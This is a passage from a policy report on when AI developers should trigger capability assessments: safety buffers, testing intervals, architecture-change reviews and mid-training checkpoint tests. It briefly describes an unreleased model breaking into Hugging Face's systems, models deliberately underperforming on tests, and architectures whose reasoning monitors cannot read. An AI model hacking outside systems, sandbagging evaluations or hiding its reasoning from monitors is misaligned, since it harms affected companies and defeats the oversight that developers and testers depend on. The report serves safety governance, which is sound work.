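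Before release, someone could also steal the model, or it could cause damage while working on the company's own systems. Google calls for suitable security around a model that has reached a threshold, whether or not it plans a release. But it has to assess the model to know that the threshold has been reached, and it may not do so until shortly before release. A model that jumps past the threshold in training could therefore be kept for months under security meant for a weaker one.

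OpenAI had two incidents in 2026 that show why this period matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Earlier testing might not have helped, because OpenAI lacked the right tests until people had used the model.

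An unreleased OpenAI model also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring tests before release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened while OpenAI was testing the model. Constantin reports that, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

Developers also differ in when they have outsiders test their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether external safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment of a model. One company answered before and another answered after. A third had completed all its external tests for situational awareness, scheming and offensive hacking before deployment, but not all of its others.

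OpenAI now treats internal use as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at external release. This narrows the gap, but alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that behaves well in them can still have crossed a capability threshold for hacking or biology. So a developer also needs capability tests before internal use to know which level of security the model requires.

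### The dispute over discretion

The case for flexible triggers is that nobody can specify in advance how the next improvement will arrive. A trigger such as "significantly more capable" covers any source of improvement, including a new architecture or better post-training. A precise rule can fail completely, as one based on a multiple of training compute does in the reference case. Anthropic found that specific testing methods can become outdated as research advances, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also argues that tests fixed ahead of time may miss new risks or set the bar too low.

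Astra is some evidence that discretion can work, since OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding and without a numerical rule requiring it to. OpenAI says it has generally taken the same caution, treating a model as having reached a new threshold when it could not rule that out.

Critics reply that outsiders can't tell when a developer has failed to use its discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The triggers have a similar weakness. If OpenAI decides that an internal agent is not a "substantial" advance, outsiders may never learn that it made that decision, and there is no number to check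 it against.

Developers have an obvious incentive to decide this way, since a full assessment takes time and may lead to expensive safeguards. But a developer can also make an honest mistake, as OpenAI did about the model that attacked Hugging Face. That mistake is a stronger argument against relying on discretion than any suspicion of bad faith, because a company that underestimates a model will also see less need to test it. A trigger that depends on noticing a large increase in capability is therefore least reliable when the increase is unexpected.

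Anthropic has introduced several checks on its own judgement. At least 200 employees receive the full, unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of a report. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the company published an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model was much riskier, but would not settle whether Anthropic should have reached that finding two months earlier, because the review is about procedure.

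Outsiders with access to the company during development are better placed to question the judgement itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, organisations that study or test AI models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. They look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They could check the company's triggers if that scope included its decisions about which models to test.

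Amodei (2026) wants some of this to become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

A developer could also keep its flexible wording but add a numerical minimum, such as a commitment to run a full assessment whenever a model scores five points higher on a published capability index than the last assessed model. It could still test sooner for other reasons. Because each assessment would reset the baseline, the rule would not become outdated as Magic's fixed score can. Five points would be a somewhat arbitrary choice, and a model could still become much better at one dangerous skill without a large rise in its overall score. But an outside assessor could check whether the developer had followed the rule, and the developer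 would have to test after a large general jump even if it thought the new model was harmless.

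## How often to test and how much safety buffer to keep

Testing on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a model has improved. It also works for improvements that involve no new model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time, because people find better prompts and tools for a model after its release, often quickly.

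A calendar trigger is weak because a jump can come the day after an assessment. The safety buffer then has to cover the whole jump, plus all the ordinary progress until the next result. A longer interval between assessments therefore requires a larger buffer.

### The buffer condition

Effective compute is the training compute an older method would have needed to match a model. Let the buffer, B, be the factor by which effective compute must grow to take a model from the warning level to the capability threshold. Suppose that steady progress multiplies effective compute by g each month, that T months pass from one assessment to the result of the next, and that a jump during that time multiplies effective compute by J.

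In the worst case, the last assessed model was just under the warning level, so the developer had no reason to act. When the next result arrives, the newest model has g^T × J times as much effective compute. It has stayed within the buffer only if

B ≥ g^T × J

T includes the time testing takes, because development continues while the testers work. With three months between assessments and one month of testing, T is four months.

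In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so g is about 1.2. The table uses this rate with the sixfold buffer from Anthropic's 2023 policy and the tenfold jump from the reference case.

| Time between assessments | T (months) | Buffer used by steady growth | Largest jump a sixfold buffer absorbs | Buffer needed for a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
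| One day | 1 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 12 |
| One month | 2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 14 |
| Three months | 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 21 |
| Six months | 7 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 36 |

Testing every three months instead of every six means less steady growth between tests, which leaves room for a noticeably larger jump. But if J is greater than B, no interval is short enough, because the condition fails even when T is zero. Frequent testing would still shorten the time such a jump goes unseen.

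The result also depends on the rate of steady growth. In October 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute, counting post-training, had grown 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a six-month interval uses up a factor of 8.0, so a sixfold buffer would fail even without a jump.

A developer could keep a larger buffer, but it would have to act much earlier. With ninefold annual growth, a model at the edge of a sixfold buffer is about 10 months from the capability threshold. With a 21-fold buffer it is nearly 17 months away, and with a 36-fold buffer nearly 20. The developer would pay for stronger safeguards, and perhaps hold back products, throughout that time. If no jump came, much of this would look unnecessary. Anthropic's 2023 policy even had a procedure for replacing tests that turned out to create a buffer larger than sixfold.

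Anthropic (2023) chose a sixfold buffer, larger than its fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue during the tests. This leaves room for 1.5-fold growth (six divided by four) while testers work. At ninefold growth a year, that takes 2.2 months, long enough for a month of testing. In the reference case, the new model goes from a fourfold to a sixfold rise in 18 days, between day 36 and day 54, so a one-month assessment begun on day 36 would finish 12 days too late.

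Developers control some of these jumps. They train models in discrete sizes, so a new model may use several times as much compute as the last one, which uses up the buffer just as a better architecture would. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who raise capabilities in small, planned steps tend to face fewer surprises. Small steps are harder to plan with a new architecture, because its full advantage may appear only at full size.

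### Jumps at random times

The buffer condition describes the worst case, in which the last assessed model was just below the warning level. If that model was far below it, a jump is less likely to carry a model past the threshold unnoticed, because the distance to the warning level adds to the buffer. The condition therefore doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice.

For a rough estimate, suppose that jumps in efficiency arrive at random at a fixed rate of λ a year, so the chance of at least one in t months is 1 − e^(−λt/12). Past gains of at least fourfold have come about once every two to five years, so λ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose also that steady ninefold growth brings the developer's models up to a threshold with a sixfold buffer, and that the developer acts as soon as a test result shows that a model has reached the warning level.

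With an ideal test that is instant and always running, a tenfold jump overshoots the buffer if the model's effective compute is already above 60% of the warning level. Steady growth takes 2.8 months to go from 60% to the warning level, so the developer is exposed for that long. Real tests lengthen this period at both ends. If a jump comes earlier and stays within the buffer, steady growth can still carry the model past the buffer before the next result. The developer also learns late when steady growth alone has brought a model to the warning level. The exposed period averages 7.8 months with assessments every three months and 10.8 months with assessments every six.

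The table gives the chance of passing the threshold before the developer sees a warning in any test result. The lower figure in each range assumes one jump every five years, and the higher figure assumes one every two years.

| Assessments | Average delay before a result reflects a jump | Chance with fourfold jumps | Chance with tenfold jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant and continuous | None | 0% | 5–11% |
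| Every three months | 2.5 months | 4–9% | 12–28% |
| Every six months | 4 months | 9–20% | 16–36% |

Halving the testing interval cuts the risk by more than half for fourfold jumps but by only about a quarter for tenfold jumps, where some risk would remain even with perfect testing. The last column probably overstates the danger, since tenfold jumps are rarer than fourfold ones. But a fixed rate based on past gains would be too low if AI systems speed up the research that produces those gains.

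In the reference case, catching the new model in time depends largely on luck. Suppose the last assessed model was just under the warning level, and the next assessment starts on a random day of the 90-day run. Before day 9, the new model would still test below the warning level. After day 24, a one-month assessment would finish too late, because the model exceeds a sixfold buffer on day 54. The assessment therefore has about a one in six chance of starting between those days. If assessments are six months apart, there is only an even chance that one starts during the run, so the overall chance falls to about one in twelve.

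Even those odds assume that the calendar rule covers models still in training. In May 2024, Anthropic said it re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for better fine-tuning. One reader asked whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards. If it applies only afterwards, the result would come an average of 75 days after training ends if tests are three months apart, and 120 days if they are six months apart.

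### Anthropic's 2024 compliance review

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first policy. Teams had finished the most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. They had used the delay to improve elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months so that nobody would have to rush this work.

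Three extra days matter very little to the buffer. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute rises by less than 2% in that time.

A more serious finding was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. To do so, testers would have to know how a model performs when it is a factor of six below the capability threshold, and nobody has seen a model at the threshold to measure back from. Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Without a value for B, a developer can't check whether its testing schedule meets the buffer condition.

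Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In this report's terms, it expected J to stay close to 1.

There were already reasons to doubt this. A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced o1, with its roughly tenfold gain. Five months earlier, Anthropic had written that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made future models unusually hard to anticipate. It had called smooth scaling laws for dangerous capabilities the ideal, because they would let developers predict when a capability would arrive. Even if capability rises smoothly with compute under one architecture, a new architecture can change the relationship.

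A better argument for low risk was that Anthropic's models were still some distance from the thresholds, but the company activated its next tier of protections only seven months after the review.

The October 2024 policy dropped the sixfold buffer and asked for informal estimates of how further training and research would change the test results. Anthropic kept this approach in version 2.2 (May 2025). If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were ready. This is a sensible way to make a small remaining buffer last longer, but it helps against a sudden efficiency gain only if the developer measures effective compute during training and stops at the limit.

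According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. That is a fair criticism of such a precise figure, but a developer that chooses a testing interval still relies on some buffer being large enough, whether or not it writes down a number.

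### What frequent testing costs

The time and resources an assessment needs depend mostly on how realistic it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days. Testing for the particular skills that a novice lacks and would need to make a weapon takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. Simulating a large part of an attack is "extremely resource intensive", and the Forum suggests that developers may have to run such simulations periodically instead of for every model.

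METR (2026) describes a study with the organisation Active Site that randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either language models or only the internet. If every three-monthly assessment required eight weeks of laboratory work instead of one month of testing, T would rise to nearly 5, and the largest jump a sixfold buffer could absorb would fall from 2.9-fold to about 2.5-fold. Recruiting participants and analysing the results would add more time.

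Anthropic found that other kinds of test also take a lot of skilled work. Realistic virtual environments require extensive engineering and secure infrastructure, and people have to review what the model does when a task involves the open internet. Human trials need reliable expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. If a full assessment takes a month, testing every three months takes up four months of a team's year. Testing every six months takes up two, which leaves more time to build better tests, as Anthropic intended.

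Estimates of the financial cost are rough. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities at perhaps millions of dollars per year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected, offered grants typically of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

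These sums are small for a developer of leading models. The training run in the reference case uses about 280 million chip-hours, which would cost around $560 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A testing budget of $5 million a year would be less than 1% of that. A shortage of experts and time probably limits a large developer more than money does.

Outside testers are short of time, model access and compute. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often shared one access point with other testers and quickly ran into its usage limits. Bigger security tests were also using so much compute that they were becoming too expensive to build.

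Longer tasks are one reason for the rising cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tests. Before about November 2025, most models soon got stuck, so a larger budget rarely changed the result. Now a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI points out that such a limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and that a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

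### Rushed tests and longer intervals

Poor elicitation uses up the buffer too. Suppose that a test understates a model's abilities by a factor of u in effective compute, because the testers missed a technique that someone else will find. The condition becomes

B ≥ u × g^T × J

With ninefold growth a year, Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month interval raises g^T by a factor of about 1.7. The longer interval is better for the buffer if the extra time reduces u by more than that factor.

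Tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities could easily reduce the safety buffer. Anthropic disclosed in its review that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step prompting alone can be worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute. A good test every six months could therefore leave more of the buffer intact than a poor test every three months.

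But a longer interval doesn't guarantee better tests. Adding step-by-step prompting shouldn't take three months, and a company can also hire more testers. The longer interval definitely increases the average delay between a jump and a result that reflects it, from 2.5 months to 4.

The best-documented criticism concerns the wording of the six-month rule. Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new policy, objected that "routinely" has no fixed meaning. If Anthropic checked every two months, for example, it might check after 5.5 months, find that no assessment was due, and not check again until 7.5 months. With a month of testing, T would be 8.5 months. Steady growth would use up a factor of 4.7 of a sixfold buffer, leaving room for a jump of only 1.3-fold.

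The critic thought six months was acceptable for now, but expected it to become too long as models approached dangerous levels and progress sped up. Testing the final version of each model before release would be safer, though the critic conceded that this would delay releases and encourage developers to rush the tests.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, replied that the objection made no sense because the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. Another commenter took a middle view, saying that the old rule seemed to require testers to finish within three months of the last evaluations. That is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, and it had presumably caused the three-day breach. The new rule set when testing should start, so it didn't guarantee a finished assessment every six months.

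The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, and invited the company to say so. The critic still objected that vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to state what Anthropic has promised or to compare it with other developers. The staff member also answered a criticism about weak elicitation, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

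Both sides had a point. The intention was clear enough for a company acting in good faith, and the difference between 6 and 7.5 months was small while its models were far from danger. Near a threshold, the same difference would use up a quarter of the remaining room for a jump. A fixed deadline for the result, including testing time, would remove the ambiguity and give outsiders a value of T to check.

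A developer can also run quick tests more often than slow ones. It could run automated comparisons every month, start a full assessment whenever they show a large change, and keep the six-month date as a backstop. If the comparisons take a few days and detect the jump, T is just over 2, and a sixfold buffer can absorb about a fourfold jump. A tenfold jump would still exceed the buffer, but the developer would get its first warning after about three weeks on average, and could tighten security and restrict use of the model while the full assessment ran.

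## Testing a new architecture before and during its full training run

A developer about to train a new architecture knows about the change long before any test result can reveal it, because its own researchers designed the architecture and tried it in small models. The developer could therefore start its safety work when it decides to use the architecture in a full-size run, without waiting to see how capable the model becomes.

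### Rules that respond to a change in design

Other industries already have triggers of this kind. A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates the accidents it could have. The federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR) sets out what an operator must do before altering the plant. It covers any addition, removal or modification that affects what a part is designed to do, how it does it, or the analysis showing that it will work.

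The operator checks each proposed change against eight criteria and needs a licence amendment before making any change that meets one of them. Four apply if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents or malfunctions already evaluated in the safety analysis report. Two apply if it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. One covers the limits set for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the last applies if the operator departs from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis. If a change meets none of the criteria and doesn't alter the licence's technical specifications, the operator can make it without an amendment, but must record its reasons in writing and send the regulator a summary at least every two years.

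The criterion about methods is especially relevant to AI. A new architecture can make a developer's old loss curve useless for comparison, or make its old prompts and tools a poor way to draw out the model's abilities. Under a similar rule, either change alone would be a reason for review, even if nobody expected the model to be more capable.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has a broader rule for chemical plants. Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating methods, except for "replacements in kind", such as a new valve identical to the old one. Before making any other change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's safety information, the employer must also carry out a second review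 before hazardous chemicals enter the modified equipment, to confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and staff have finished their training. A plant can need both reviews without increasing its output, whereas a raw-compute trigger applies only when more compute is used.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles a problem closer to this one, since makers of AI medical devices often retrain their models. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; current version August 2025) explains how a maker can get planned changes approved in advance. The plan lists each change, the methods and pass marks for testing it, and its risks and benefits. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan will probably need one. If retraining alters the architecture,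 even just the number of layers, the maker should justify each alteration. The maker should also compare the modified device with both the original and the most recent version, so that a series of small changes doesn't escape notice.

A frontier developer could combine these ideas by publishing a list of routine changes, such as cleaner data or more layers of the same kind, and reviewing any other change before the full run. The hard part would be deciding what belongs on the list, because nearly every new model changes something, and a small adjustment to attention might improve efficiency by 5% or by a factor of ten. The list would need to be long enough that staff don't face constant reviews and learn to rush them, but short enough that an important change still gets reviewed.

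The nuclear rule also relies on the operator to judge whether a change meets the criteria. The written evaluation makes that judgement easier to check later. But the operator starts from a detailed analysis of how its plant can fail, and AI developers have nothing as reliable to compare a new architecture with.

### What AI frameworks do about architecture

In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capability can rise dramatically "without significant increase in scale, e.g., via algorithmic improvements". Its first framework included a "major algorithmic breakthrough" trigger, which was closer to a design-change trigger than anything in the current rules of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

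Today's rules are mostly based on what a model can do. Google doesn't list architecture among the inputs to its light tests, although a model's provenance might cover it. Microsoft's February 2026 framework calls for a deeper assessment when a model shows leading indicators of high-risk capabilities.

Developers' practice may be ahead of the published rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, research and assessment teams often work together to identify planned training runs that could bring a large jump in capabilities. The factors they consider include the planned compute, whether the model is due to be a major launch, and "significant architectural or algorithmic improvements", which developers call compute multipliers. If they expect the model to go well beyond the frontier, they may study possible threats in advance and recommend stronger safeguards, closer monitoring or changes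 to the training data. This is very nearly a design-change trigger, but the Forum is only describing what some developers do, and its description doesn't oblige any developer to do the same.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code of Practice, allows lighter testing of a new model that is similar to one the developer has already found safe. To qualify, the new model must bring no new risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and have no known difference, in architecture or otherwise, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A new architecture can therefore disqualify a model from lighter testing even if its scores are the same, but it doesn't require a test at any particular time.

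The same draft also covers architectures that could weaken a safeguard without raising capability. A trigger based on capability would miss such a change. For example, some architectures could let a model reason in long lists of numbers that people and monitors cannot read, instead of in words. METR proposes that the developer avoid training such models at frontier scale. If competition makes that impossible, the developer should be open about the risks and work on other ways to monitor the model.

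### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Small trial runs can show whether a design change is likely to matter. The developer trains the old and new architectures at several levels of compute, measures their loss, and calculates the efficiency gain at each level. If the gain rises steadily with compute, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, the developer can extrapolate the trend to the full run.

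Suppose the trials for the reference case give these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the full run | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.0002% | 2.0 (measured) |
| 10^22 | 0.002% | 2.65 (measured) |
| 10^23 | 0.02% | 3.5 (measured) |
| 10^24 | 0.2% | 4.6 (forecast) |
| 5×10^26 | 100% | About 10 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.32, so the gain at compute C is

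G(C) = 2.0 × (C / 10^21)^0.1215

At 5×10^26 FLOP, this comes to 9.9.

Someone who saw only the smallest run would expect a twofold gain and not be alarmed, since Anthropic's old trigger required a fourfold rise. Even the largest trial falls short of fourfold. The warning sign is the trend across trials, which comparing each one with a fixed number would not reveal.

Small errors in the measured gains can change the forecast a lot. If the first gain were really 2.2 and the last 3.15, each about 10% away from the measured value, the same method would predict a gain of about 6 in the full run. If they were 1.8 and 3.85, it would predict nearly 16. For safety decisions, the developer should plan for the upper end of that range, because preparing for too large a jump usually does less harm than being caught unprepared.

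Another trial, at 10^24 FLOP, would narrow the range. The forecast gain at that scale is 4.6, compared with 3.5 if the gain had stopped growing. Training the new model would take a little over four hours on the full-size cluster. If the developer had no old-architecture model to compare it with, training one with 4.6×10^24 FLOP would take about another 20 hours. It is worth using a day of computing to find out whether the 90-day run will produce a tenfold jump.

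METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, makes such forecasts part of the decision to train. Its stricter measures apply once a developer catches up. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training won't pass a capability threshold before the necessary safeguards are in place. The evidence includes test results, scaling laws and records of what earlier models did. A third party must approve the case, and the developer may not train further than the case allows.

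This works for a new architecture only if the developer fits a new scaling law. A safety case based on the old architecture might conclude that training is safe up to 10^27 FLOP. The new model in the reference case would use half that compute but perform like a model with the old architecture trained with 5×10^27 FLOP. The template partly guards against this by also requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

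### How reliable the forecasts are

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The hypothetical trials above require a shorter extrapolation, by a factor of 5,000 in compute from the largest trial.

But the smaller models used to forecast GPT-4's loss were trained with the same method as GPT-4. A developer with a new architecture has fewer trial models to work from and must forecast the efficiency gain as well as the loss. On the reference case's hypothetical loss curve, an error of just 0.005 in the predicted final loss would put the estimate of a tenfold gain anywhere from 7.6-fold to 13-fold. A forecast with that error could warn the developer of a large jump, but not establish whether the model will stay within a tenfold safety buffer.

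Benchmark scores are harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and did well overall. But on a task that tests whether a model judges a past decision by its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on a range of tasks and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely, and a new architecture is a much bigger change.

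Even loss and measured capability can diverge, as they did when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026. Someone who had predicted the loss perfectly could still have been badly wrong about what the finished models could do.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether abilities appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks that small models couldn't do at all and larger ones could. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on some arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities behave like this, small-scale trials will give no sign of them.

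Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability often come from the scoring. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is correct. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

Gradual improvement in a model's skills makes them easier to forecast, but the danger can still rise sharply because many harmful tasks are all-or-nothing. Suppose an attack on a network has 20 steps, and one failure ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 98%, it completes the attack 67% of the time, more than five times as often.

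A safety team should therefore track the individual steps. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to design tests that break hard tasks into component skills or give partial credit. The arithmetic holds only if the steps are independent and the testers know what the steps are. A more capable model might recover from a failed step or find a route with only five steps.

The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden gain in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring was continuous. Small trial models of a new architecture would probably have a loss above that level. The full-size model would reach that level with less compute than the old architecture needed, perhaps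 in the middle of the run.

The evidence is weakest for dangerous skills. Early in 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would solve 87% of a well-known set of software problems by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%, so the forecast was fairly close. However, it covered ordinary software work, and it extended a trend across many released models rather than predicting the first model with a new architecture. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that developers could not yet reliably predict what a rise in benchmark scores would mean for real-world abilities. A year later, OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

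When OpenAI published the first version of its framework, Mowshowitz identified the underlying problem in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which is that a developer that learns from each model in turn may fail to anticipate the next one when progress is discontinuous. Forecasts from small training runs reduce that danger for general capability and give a developer good reason to prepare, but they can't show that the full model will lack a particular dangerous skill.

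### The reference case through its 90 days

Once the full run starts, the developer can measure the model itself. The table follows the reference case, again assuming that the tenfold gain holds from the first day and that the developer uses compute at a constant rate.

| Day | Training compute used (FLOP) | Effective compute relative to the last assessed model | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5×10^25 | 1 | The new model matches the old one |
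| 18 | 1×10^26 | 2 | A twofold trigger goes off |
| 36 | 2×10^26 | 4 | A fourfold trigger goes off, and a month-long assessment begins |
| 54 | 3×10^26 | 6 | The model passes the end of a sixfold buffer |
| 66 | 3.7×10^26 | 7.3 | The assessment reports |
| 90 | 5×10^26 | 10 | The main training run ends |

If the gain instead grew with compute, as in the invented trials, the model would start a little more slowly. It would match the old one on about day 12 and reach a fourfold rise on about day 40.

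The report on day 66 describes the model as it was on day 36. By then, the model has 1.8 times as much effective compute as the tested checkpoint, so readers would need to allow for the extra training before relying on a reassuring result. An alarming result would mean that the developer had spent up to 30 days training a dangerous model under security meant for a weaker one.

Testing earlier doesn't necessarily help. If a team began an assessment on day 9 and reported on day 39, the model would by then have used 4.3 times as much compute as the tested checkpoint. If the team started again at once, it would report on day 69, when the ratio would be 1.8. For a third report, on day 99, the finished model would have used only 1.3 times as much compute as the tested checkpoint. Early results go out of date fastest because each day of training at that stage adds a larger proportion to the compute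 used so far.

METR's example framework relies on more frequent light tests. It suggests one at each doubling of effective compute (here, days 18, 36 and 72) and one after each stage of post-training. It also suggests tests before new teams get access to the model, before the model receives new tools and before it starts running significant internal operations. The developer has to justify its choice of trigger points, as the EU Code requires. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a developer must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting a full assessment that its security is adequate. In the reference case, that deadline would fall on day 64.

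The developer can also compare the new run with the records of its last training run. On day 5, the new model has the loss that the old one had on day 50, so the comparison would reveal the tenfold gain within the first week, a month before the fourfold trigger goes off. This works only if the developer measured both models on the same text and handled the learning rate similarly.

### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

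Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of a run, which makes the loss fall noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of the run was saved before this drop, so it looks worse than a finished model trained with the same compute.

A small difference in loss can delay the trigger by weeks. Suppose the unfinished schedule adds 0.01 to the new model's loss. On the invented loss curve, its fourfold rise on day 36 would look like a 2.4-fold rise. The fourfold trigger would go off only on day 62, when the true rise would be nearly sevenfold, and the month-long assessment would finish two days after the end of the run.

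The developer can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and finishing the learning rate schedule early on the copy. If that takes a tenth of the compute used so far, doing it on day 36 would use 4% of the whole run's compute. The developer could use less compute by measuring how much the old model improved as its learning rate fell and assuming the new one will improve by the same amount. But a new architecture may respond differently, so the developer would want to check that assumption at least once.

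A lack of post-training can hide even more of a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmark results may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning. An untuned model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to an exam question with more exam questions.

Comparing such a checkpoint with a finished product is especially misleading. Suppose reasoning training gave the last assessed model a roughly tenfold gain on some tasks, but the new checkpoints haven't had that training yet. On those tasks, the new model would seem to trail the old one throughout the main run and match it only on day 90. After its own reasoning training, it would be about ten times ahead. The developer should compare untuned models with each other, or give the checkpoint some quick post-training before testing it.

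The developer could fine-tune the checkpoint to follow instructions and use tools, reusing the post-training data from its last model. Fine-tuning with 1% of the compute used by day 36 would take the cluster under nine hours. It would probably add only part of the capability that months of reinforcement learning add later.

Testers may also fail to draw out abilities that the checkpoint already has, because they developed their prompts and tools for the old architecture. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. The Frontier Model Forum says that unexpectedly low scores can justify more testing, since they may come from a faulty set-up or a model deliberately underperforming. If a new architecture's loss is falling quickly while its scores stay flat, the developer should investigate before concluding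 that the model is safe.

A high score on a checkpoint is therefore much more informative than a low one. If the model can already do something dangerous on day 36, the finished model will very likely be able to as well, and the developer can tighten security at once. If it can't, the developer has learned only that the ability had not appeared by then in that form.

Light tests make up for some of this because the developer can repeat them. A single low score means little, but scores from successive checkpoints given the same quick post-training show how fast the model is improving. In 2025, the Forum reported that some developers had started building dashboards to track loss and benchmark scores during training, though this was not yet established practice. It cautioned that the best indicators may vary with the architecture. A developer should choose several before the run begins, when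 it can't yet favor the ones that look reassuring.

### What a hold point would cost

A hold point is a stage at which work stops until someone confirms it is safe to continue. Examples include the review before a chemical plant restarts and METR's safety case before each scale-up. In a training run, the developer would save a checkpoint, stop, and resume from it after the review.

The run in the reference case costs $6.2 million a day, based on the $560 million total estimated earlier. Stopping on day 36 for a month-long assessment would leave about $187 million of chip time unused, a third of the cost of the run. A three-day stop for light tests would cost about $19 million.

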